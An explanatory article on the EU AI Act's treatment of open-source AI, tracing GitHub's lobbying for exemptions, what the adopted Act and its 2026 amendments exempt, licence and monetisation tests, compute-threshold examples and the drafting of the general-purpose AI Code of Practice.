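# The EU AI Act's open-source provisions and GitHub's response

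## The AI Act and what GitHub asked of it before adoption

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, amended it and adopted it in 2024. Most of the law concerns finished products. During the negotiations, developers of open-source software (code that anyone may use, change and pass on) feared that the law would apply to them too, and GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, lobbied on their behalf.

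### How the Act sorts AI

The Act's duties depend mainly on what an AI product is for. The same technique can be harmless in a photo app and consequential in a hiring tool. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk.

The Act's strictest rules prohibit nine practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. Legislators added the ninth in July 2026 through an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That ban covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

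The next category is high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Their makers will have to manage risks, meet quality criteria for training data, draw up technical documentation and run a quality management system. These requirements do not apply yet because the technical standards were late. The amending law moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

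Transparency duties for a third group of systems began on 2 August 2026. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, writes that these duties are meant to help people notice when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at synthetic content. The Act leaves all other systems largely unregulated.

This scheme does not easily fit the large models behind chatbots, because they have no single use to classify. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) noted that they can perform many tasks and that other companies build them into many different systems. The Act therefore places separate duties on the provider of such a model, regardless of the products built on it. These duties cover, among other things, information about how the model was trained and respect for copyright. As a working definition,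 the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, according to a press release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. At 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, and imposes heavier duties.

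### The vocabulary, applied to one small project

Suppose a student in Porto trains a small model to pick out the skills and job titles in a Portuguese CV. The student posts the model, the training code and the dataset on GitHub in a public repository, a project folder that anyone can view and copy. The licence lets anyone reuse all three.

The student has shared a model, a file of numbers learned from data that turns an input into an output. It is not yet an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as machine-based and able to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A bare model might fit that wording, but a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) excludes it. The recital, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*,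 states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface. If the student adds a web page where visitors can paste in a CV and see the list of skills, the result is an AI system.

The model, the code, the dataset and the web page are all components in the everyday sense of the word. The AI Act gives no official definition, since Article 3 defines "safety component" but not "AI component".

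A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The student's model does only one job, so it is not general-purpose and has no provider under the Act until it becomes part of an AI system. Placing on the market means making something available in the EU for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A company that gives its product away can therefore still be placing it on the market. A student who shares coursework is probably not engaged in commercial activity.

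If a recruitment firm copies the model, builds it into a program that ranks job applicants, and sells the program under its own brand, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. It would also be a provider if it kept the program for its own hiring, because the Act treats "putting into service", the first use of a system for its intended purpose, the same as selling it.

The line between model and system is less clear than this suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, found that official definitions mostly derive from those of the OECD, a group of richer countries, and that successive revisions made them more ambiguous. As a result, it can be unclear who has which obligations after a modification. If the recruitment firm retrains the student's model on its own files and filters the output,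 it is not obvious which of those changes alters the model and which alters only the system around it.

### Why a code host cared

GitHub, which hosts code repositories, counted 83 million developers worldwide in October 2022, more than 22 million of them in Europe. According to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, the company had represented open-source developers in the EU's deliberations since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

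GitHub had done this before. In *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access* (2023), Peter Cihon, GitHub's senior policy manager, told Tech Brew that the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive had been a "wake-up call" for open-source developers. After they got involved, the directive's final text distinguished platforms that host copyrighted content from platforms for open-source collaboration. GitHub wanted a similar distinction in the AI Act.

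GitHub's position paper *EU AI Act* (October 2022) sets out the worry most precisely. The Council's draft at the time covered "general purpose AI systems", including open-source ones, and applied its requirements even to a pre-trained model that its user would still have to adapt. GitHub warned that this could apply to a researcher or lone developer who shared a model publicly without intending to become a commercial supplier. If the student's model had been general purpose, uploading the file might have been enough to subject the student to duties meant for the recruitment firm.

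The draft also placed obligations on any "distributor", meaning anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available. That definition could cover sites that host models, including GitHub. GitHub compared itself to a logistics company that carries parts between manufacturers, and asked for wording to make clear that it was not a distributor.

Its argument rested on a diagram of six layers of software, from the management of computing hardware up to the user interface, with the trained model somewhere in the middle. Nobody can put a system into service with one layer alone, GitHub reasoned, so the code in each layer should stay outside the law. The paper asked for five changes:

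- a recital stating that code and models which cannot produce outputs directly are not AI systems
- a clearer meaning for "distributor"
- a research exemption that also covers the sharing of open-source code and models
- the deletion of the Council's clause on pre-trained models
- recognition of open source's role in research and development

GitHub suggested wording for a limited exemption. The Act would still cover open-source systems that someone put into service as part of a high-risk system, even free of charge. GitHub wanted to avoid giving companies a reason to release a product as open source just to escape the rules.

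### The campaign of 2023

Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, made a broader case at the EU Open Source Policy Summit in Brussels on 3 February 2023. In the speech, which GitHub published as *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI*, he called for open-source developers to be exempt from the Act and for the burden to fall on "entities shipping products". He argued that open-source developers are often volunteers and have no compliance departments. He also cited an estimate that open source adds up to €95 billion to the EU's economic output. That estimate comes from a 2021 study by OpenForum Europe, which soon afterwards joined GitHub's campaign. It covers open-source software in general, so it is poor evidence for the value of open AI models.

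By the spring, Parliament's negotiators had drafted an exemption. It took open-source components out of the law unless someone marketed them or put them into service as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Its last sentence, however, withheld the exemption from general-purpose models. In April GitHub and seven other organisations wrote to four members of Parliament to have that sentence struck out. The letter, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, also carried the names of:

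- EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models
- LAION, a German non-profit that releases datasets and models
- Hugging Face, a company that runs a large site for sharing models
- OpenForum Europe, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future, which promote open software, knowledge and culture

The signatories accepted that commercial and high-risk systems should face requirements. Their main example was a research project in which EleutherAI had released 154 versions of each of 16 models, which they estimated would mean nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database. That figure assumes a regulator would require every version to be registered, although most are snapshots of the same 16 models at different stages of training.

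The letter did not succeed, and Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 kept the exclusion, now worded for "foundation models", then the usual name for large models that others adapt. It also added Article 28b, which set duties for providers of these models. In *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*, GitHub's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley (2023), welcomed the exemption for components but doubted that open-source developers, academics and non-profits could comply with obligations "tailored for products".

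The fullest statement followed on 26 July 2023, in a policy paper by GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement issued the same day, named Parliament's foundation-model rules as the prompt. The paper itself, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, on EleutherAI's site, made five requests:

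1. The Act should define "AI component", a term that Parliament's draft used without explaining it.
2. It should make clear that developing open-source components together, and sharing them in public repositories, does not subject developers to its requirements.
3. It should set up the AI Office that Parliament had proposed, and the office should work with open-source developers.
4. Its exception for research should permit limited testing in real-world conditions.
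5. Its duties for foundation models should be proportionate, with a baseline for all such models in service or on the market and further duties only for those that companies deploy commercially or that pass a set threshold.

The second request mattered most for the student in Porto, since it would make clear that uploading does not count as placing on the market. The fourth would have helped with the web page, because Parliament's draft appeared to deny the research exception to public demonstrations. The co-authors acknowledged that Parliament wrote that restriction to close a loophole.

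The fifth request concerned groups like EleutherAI, which had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group without a legal entity. It did not help models built for one narrow task. Article 28b would have required providers to keep documentation for ten years, and the six organisations asked who in a volunteer group would be responsible for it. Volunteers usually train on borrowed computers and cannot log the energy use themselves. The organisations considered the quality management system the biggest obstacle, since it presupposes a final product and staff who know the law.

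These concrete difficulties are more persuasive than the general appeals to innovation around them. The paper objected that one paragraph of Article 28b might force projects to hire outside auditors, yet it included the same paragraph in the baseline duties it proposed for everyone. Its figures also complicate Dohmke's picture of the volunteer. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and start-ups, and two to large technology companies.

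### From agreement to enforcement

Parliament and the Council reached an informal deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* says the adopted text exempts providers of open general-purpose models from some duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

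The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists one exception, Article 101, which contains the fines, so for a year the Commission could not fine providers for breaching those duties.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and fine providers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*,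 the AI Office will continue to hold technical talks with providers of the most advanced models, and may use its new powers where talks are not enough.

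## What the adopted Act exempts and what it does not

Linux Foundation Europe lists four provisions of the Act that reduce open-source developers' duties. Article 2(12) covers finished AI systems, Article 25(4) covers parts of high-risk systems, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose models. Of these four, the amending law of July 2026 changed only Article 25(4).

### Open systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. The Act still applies if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, if the system falls under the prohibitions in Article 5, or if it falls under Article 50, which sets transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows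 no change to Article 2(12).

The exemption relieves developers of very little, because systems outside those three categories have hardly any duties. The main one is in Article 4, which requires providers and professional users to help their staff understand AI, and the amending law softened it. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, also calls the exemption "largely formal", but its reason is that open developers must still have a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Those duties fall on providers of general-purpose models, whom Article 2(12) does not mention.

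Parliament's position of June 2023 exempted AI components, in an Article 2(5e), whereas the adopted text exempts AI systems. The change makes almost no difference to the student in Porto, since few duties apply to the bare model anyway. But it raises the new question of what counts as a "free and open-source AI system". A 2024 session summary from EOLE, a European conference on open-source law, noted that the term's meaning remains uncertain. If the student publishes the web page's code, but the page sends each CV to a company's closed model, the Act does not settle whether the result is an open system.

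Article 2(12) does not exempt open image generators from the new ban on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. Under the European Union's amending law, the ban covers tools built to produce such images. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, and a recital mentions open-source release as a factor to consider. This falls well short of an exemption, but it is sensible because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

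### Open parts of high-risk products

Because a company that builds a high-risk system depends on its suppliers for information, Article 25(4) requires the company and each supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The rule does not apply to people who publish tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, part of the Act's explanatory text, encourages these developers instead to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short standard descriptions of a model or dataset.

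The 2024 version of this rule covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, and the amending law added suppliers of an "AI model". *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide meant to record every amendment, omits this change. The open-source sentence still lists only tools, services, processes and components. A lawyer could therefore argue that the law now treats models and components as different things, so that a narrow open model like the student's has lost its protection. But the European Commission's *Recital 103* counts models among open-source components, so the student is probably safe.

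The provider of an open general-purpose model has no such protection. If a manufacturer builds the model into a high-risk product, Article 25(4) calls for a written agreement between the provider and the manufacturer. Such an agreement seems hard to arrange for a publicly downloadable model, because the provider does not know who has a copy. This will start to matter in practice when the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

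### Open general-purpose models

The substantive exemptions are those for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text that includes the 2026 changes, sets four main duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

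Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts them from appointing a representative. To qualify, the licence must let others access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters, including the weights (the learned numbers), and information on the model's architecture and use. Neither exemption covers models with systemic risk, whose providers have the further duties that the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out.

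| Duty of the provider | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Required |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
| EU representative, if based outside the EU | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |
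| Cooperation with the authorities | Required | Required |
| Notifying the Commission | Does not apply | Required, within two weeks |
| Model evaluation and mitigation of systemic risks | Does not apply | Required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Does not apply | Required |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Does not apply | Required |

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an exempt provider must still publish information on the model's use. This must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a system. A good model card would already contain most of this.

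The Act still requires a copyright policy and a training summary for open-source models because open weights do not reveal what data a model was trained on. Under the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, authors and publishers can reserve their works from text and data mining, the automated copying on which AI training depends. Someone who downloads a model cannot tell from the weights whether its developer respected those reservations. *Recital 104* gives this as the reason for keeping both duties. The reason is a good one, and it applies to volunteer projects as much as to companies. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they need not retrain a model if doing so would be impossible or a disproportionate burden.

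### Licences and the charge of open-washing

The Act's articles do not define a free and open-source licence. Recital 102, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes one that lets users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the work, which is open to dispute. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University compared more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 dimensions of openness. Many systems that their makers called open source offered downloadable weights at best, with little disclosed about their training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse called this "open-washing" and warned against letting any single feature, such as the licence, decide whether a model is open. A legal exemption that depends on the licence gives companies another reason to call their models open source.

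The European Commission's guidelines answer part of this charge. They disqualify licences that:

- allow only non-commercial or research use
- forbid users to pass the model on
- require an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- require separate commercial licences for particular uses

A licence may require users to credit the author or to share modified versions on the same terms. Meta promoted its Llama 3.1 models as open source in 2024, but their licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which would be enough to disqualify the models from the Act's open-source exemption.

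The guidelines do much less about data. inno3 calls the Act's definition of open source minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. A company can publish its weights under Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive licence, keep its dataset private, and still qualify. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected to this. The public summary of training content gives some information about the data, but not enough to rebuild the model.

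The guidelines are also not quite consistent about restrictions on use. The European Commission first rules out all restrictions except terms on attribution and on sharing under the same licence. A few paragraphs later it accepts safety terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The Open Source Definition, the standard most programmers use, allows no such limits. A clause against building weapons would presumably pass the Commission's test, but it is unclear how many more uses a licence could forbid before the model lost its exemption.

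### Making money from an open model

A model with a suitable licence still does not qualify for the exemptions if the provider charges for it in some other way. The European Commission's text of recital 103 excludes components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised", giving technical support and software platforms as examples. Read literally, this would exclude much of the open-source industry, where companies commonly give the software away and sell support.

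The European Commission reads the recital more generously in its guidelines. A provider may sell optional support, or a premium version with extra features, as long as the model itself stays free to use. A provider loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access, if businesses must pay for a model that academics use free, or if it hosts the model only on its own site and charges for entry or shows advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the provider needs it only for the model's security. Transactions between microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover) do not count as monetisation.

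This reading is workable, but a court could return to the recital's stricter wording. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. For now the Commission's view matters most, since it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. That enforcement has begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

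### What counts as commercial activity

A developer needs an exemption only if the Act applies. For a general-purpose model, that normally depends on whether someone has supplied it "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase the Act does not define. The European Commission lists the first upload of a general-purpose model to a public repository as an example of placing on the market, but adds that each case needs its own assessment in line with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, whether an activity is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by hobbyists do not count. A student who uploads one model would therefore fall outside the Act. The position of a non-profit that releases a new model every few months is less certain, because under the Blue Guide non-profits can also act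 commercially.

GitHub and its allies had anticipated this. In the 2023 paper on EleutherAI's site, they asked legislators to build on Parliament's recitals 12a to 12c. Recital 12b stated that sharing open-source components on open repositories should not count as placing them on the market. The adopted recital 103 is weaker, stating only that such sharing is not in itself monetisation. So a developer who uploads a model and earns nothing from it can be fairly confident of keeping the exemption, but cannot be sure of being outside the Act.

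The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, handles open-source software better than the AI Act does. GitHub lobbied on that law too. The law's recitals state that supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity when the maker does not monetise it, and that merely hosting software on an open repository does not make it available on the market. The law also gives lighter duties to "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support a project over many years, a category the AI Act does not have.

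The sentence about hosting would have mattered to GitHub, which asked in 2022 for a clearer meaning of "distributor". The definition in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act is as broad as the one GitHub complained about. The guidelines help in one respect, because when a developer uploads a general-purpose model to someone else's repository, the European Commission regards the developer, not the host, as the provider.

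### A worked example

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

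This is above the European Commission's mark of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models. The mark is only an indication, so a model trained with 10^24 operations still falls outside the category if transcribing speech is all it does well, and an unusually versatile model below the mark could fall inside it. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation because the examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups. The EleutherAI models that GitHub and its allies used as their main example in 2023 would now fall below the mark. The largest had 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations.

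If the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model releases it under Apache 2.0 and publishes the required information, it is exempt from the two documentation duties and doesn't need to appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

Suppose a second developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on new data. The European Commission normally regards that developer as the provider of a new model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation, which for this model would take about 1.3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of CVs uses one forty-thousandth of the original computation, so the second developer takes on none of these duties. Even above the threshold, the duties would cover only the modification and its data. If the second developer does not know the original computation and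 cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

Changing the licence has a larger effect. If the original developer allows only non-commercial use, the model no longer qualifies as open source, and all the duties in Articles 53 and 54 apply. A university group that chose such a licence to keep companies from profiting would have more paperwork than if it had allowed commercial use. It might still avoid these duties if the release was not a commercial activity, or if it had developed the model solely for scientific research, which the Act exempts separately.

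A recruitment firm then builds the Apache-licensed version into a tool that screens job applicants. Like the firm that copied the student's model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Publishing the tool as open source would not exempt it, because Article 2(12) does not cover high-risk systems. The firm will need to know a lot about the model. Article 53(2) frees the model's developer from preparing documentation for companies like this one, but under Article 25(4) the developer is still expected to agree in writing what information to provide.

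A much larger model gets none of this relief. With 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so every duty in the table applies, whatever the licence. The provider can try to persuade the European Commission that the model is less capable than its size suggests, but it cannot avoid the classification by citing its safety measures.

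As of August 2025, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide for developers, reported no known open model with systemic risk. Anyone could already download the largest Llama 3.1 model, which is about the size of the 400-billion-parameter example, but its licence does not meet the Commission's test. Other large downloadable models had stayed under the threshold by using only part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

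The guide's statement may well be out of date, because developers have had sixteen months since it appeared and tripling the computation would have been enough to cross the threshold. Developers who build on a large open model should first check the list of models with systemic risk, which Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and keep current.

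## GitHub's verdict and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, GitHub's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley, said in Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source* that it "still remains to be seen" whether the law had done enough for open-source AI. She was glad that the Act dealt with open source at all, but codes of practice and other supporting texts were still unwritten. She said GitHub would work to make sure that developers could follow them in practice.

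*Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*, a GitHub blog post from the same year, is no more specific. It mentions GitHub's work in the EU "to secure an improved AI Act" without naming the improvements.

McKinley was clearer about what should count as open. She welcomed the definition of open-source AI being drafted by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition. She thought it encouraged transparency while avoiding the problems of requiring all training data to be public. This position put GitHub closer to the Act than to researchers such as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, who wanted much more disclosure about data.

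### The requests of 2023 and the adopted text

McKinley had reason to wait for the supporting texts, but the Act's own articles were already final, so they can be compared with the five requests that GitHub and its five co-authors made in July 2023.

They had asked for a definition of "AI component" and got only the description in recital 103. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights of its own, so developers cannot rely on it as they could on an article.

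The paper also asked for assurance that people who build components together and share them in public repositories would not fall under the Act. The Act provides relief for open components in Article 25(4) but only a weak sentence on repositories in recital 103, so legislators only partly met the request that mattered most to a code host.

The AI Office that the co-authors asked for has existed since early 2024. They had also hoped it would work with open-source developers in particular, but no article obliges it to. Article 56 does let industry, academia and civil society help draw up codes of practice, and open-source groups later took part.

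The clearest shortfall is in real-world testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until a product reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems if a national authority approves a plan and participants normally give informed consent. The test may last six months, with one possible extension. The student in Porto could still put a skills-listing page online, because the Act imposes few requirements on such a system. To try out a tool that ranks real job applicants, the student would have to go through the whole procedure. That is a heavy burden for a small research group, though an untested ranking tool could lead to people losing out on jobs.

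Proportionate duties for large models were the co-authors' biggest success. The Act's two tiers of duties follow the structure they proposed. The baseline duties omit the quality management system, which the co-authors had called the biggest obstacle for volunteers. The Act even exempts most open models from documentation the co-authors had been willing to accept.

### What allies and critics made of it

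One of GitHub's allies criticised that extra exemption. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), written days after the political deal, Paul Keller agreed that the two tiers closely resembled the joint proposal, but he objected to the separate exemption for open models that legislators had "bolted" onto them. He argued that any well-run open project documents its work, so the exemption saves good developers little work. It also allows an open model to be less well documented than a closed one, which gives companies a reason to adopt an open licence while ignoring its spirit. Keller wanted to keep the exemption for AI systems and drop it for general-purpose models.

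He was right that the exemption rewards the wrong thing. But the incentive is probably weaker than he feared, because a company can only use the exemption by giving away its weights, which is a lot to give up to skip some paperwork.

Creative Commons, another co-author, was more content. Its post of 11 December 2023, *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version*, called the deal promising on the basis of early reports. Creative Commons liked that providers would only have to summarise their training data, whereas Parliament's version had seemed to require details of each copyrighted work. But it thought the computing threshold for systemic risk seemed arbitrary and had little connection to a model's effects in the world. It also worried that, because providers must respect EU copyright rules even if they train their models elsewhere, the strictest jurisdiction could set the standard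 for everyone.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, was the most critical. Castro's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* objected that developers would lose the exemption if they sold technical support or carried advertising. The Commission's guidelines have since softened this rule for optional support. Castro also saw a loophole in the exemption for scientific research, since a company could turn an openly licensed academic model into a product. This worry seems overstated, because a company that sells a high-risk product built on an academic model has the same duties as any other provider. His better point was that projects with many scattered contributors and no company behind them have nobody to work through a complicated law. A firm that develops an open model by itself can comply as easily as one with a closed model.

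### Drafting the Code

The GPAI Code of Practice was the supporting text that mattered most to model developers. The Act states providers' duties in general terms, and the Code describes concrete ways to meet them. The AI Office picked thirteen independent experts to write it, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs of four working groups. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group handled transparency and copyright, the subjects that concern ordinary open models, and the other three handled systemic risk.

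The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The chairs also held workshops for model providers and met representatives of the member states and Parliament. By the end, more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part, according to an AI Office message reposted by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies.

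The European Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). A second followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May, but the final version did not appear until 10 July. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights in copyright, took part in the process. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it blames the delay on stakeholders who pushed back against the text.

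The Code is voluntary, but providers have good reasons to sign it. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Other providers must show compliance by other means, such as comparing their own measures with the Code's, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance, but it is the simplest way to demonstrate it, and open-source projects would have lost that option if they could not follow the Code at all.

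### The dispute over acceptable use policies

An acceptable use policy lists the uses that a model's provider forbids. Companies that run a model on their own servers can enforce the policy by closing a user's account. Developers can't do this with people who have downloaded the model, because those people don't use it through an account.

The first draft called for guidelines from providers on permitted and prohibited uses, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was far more detailed, with an appendix listing the essential elements of an acceptable use policy. These included forbidden actions, criteria for suspending users, grounds for terminating accounts, and an acknowledgement from users that they had read and accepted the terms. The Act's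 annexes already included "the acceptable use policies applicable" in a model's documentation, but the second draft turned this duty to document whatever policy applies into a template written for online services.

The OSI, which took part in the drafting process, objected on principle. The sixth rule of its Open Source Definition forbids licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, so developers could not ban particular uses, as the draft Code required, and still offer open source. The OSI added that such bans would not work because users could remove or ignore them. *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* says that the OSI raised the issue after the first draft, saw no improvement in the second, and then wrote to the chairs with unnamed "like-minded organizations".

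The conflict was narrower than the OSI's account suggests. The second draft already exempted open models without systemic risk from the whole documentation commitment, including the appendix on acceptable use. But a copyright measure still affected them, because the copyright rules applied to every general-purpose model. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the second draft required providers to prohibit copyright-infringing uses in their policies.

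That measure changed with each version, as did a related one on models that reproduce protected works.

| Version | Restrictions on use | Preventing infringing output |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Guidelines on permitted and prohibited uses | Measures in the products built on the model |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Policy must ban copyright infringement | Best efforts to stop the model fitting its training data too closely |
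| Third draft, March 2025 | Same ban, but not for open models | Reasonable efforts against memorising protected works |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Same ban, but open models need only alert users | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards |

According to the OSI, the third draft also made acceptable use policies in general optional. Peukert and Castets-Renard, the two experts responsible for copyright, signed the section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that contains the copyright exemption. COMMUNIA (2025) welcomed the exemption because, like the OSI, it held that a licence with such a ban would no longer qualify as open source. The timing suggests that the letter helped, although the experts had hundreds of other comments to consider and the OSI is the only source for the letter's effect.

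The final Code narrowed this concession slightly. Providers of open models must now state in the model's documentation that copyright-infringing uses are prohibited, without affecting the open-source nature of the licence. This is a sensible compromise. Infringement is illegal whether or not a licence forbids it, so the notice informs users as well as a contractual ban would.

The first draft of the Code of Practice would have required model providers to take some responsibility for infringing output from other people's products. COMMUNIA (2024) reports that participants at a working-group meeting objected on behalf of open projects, which often lack a stable core of maintainers to run a compliance policy for years. The experts removed the measure from the second draft and applied the later versions to the model itself.

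### What the final Code asks of open models

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter does not bind providers of open models without systemic risk, because the Act exempts them from the underlying duties. The table in the second draft gives an idea of what they can leave out, as it listed the steps of the training process, the hardware and energy used, the results of all tests, and the organisations that employed people to create or label data. A careful open project would publish some of this anyway, but the Act does not require it to, a gap Keller complained of.

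The copyright chapter applies to open and closed models alike. Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) has signatories commit to five measures:

- write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it current and make someone responsible for it
- when collecting data from the web, respect paywalls and leave out sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale
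- obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated crawlers where they may go, and other widely accepted signals that an author has opted out
- build in safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training material, and warn users against infringing uses
- name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints

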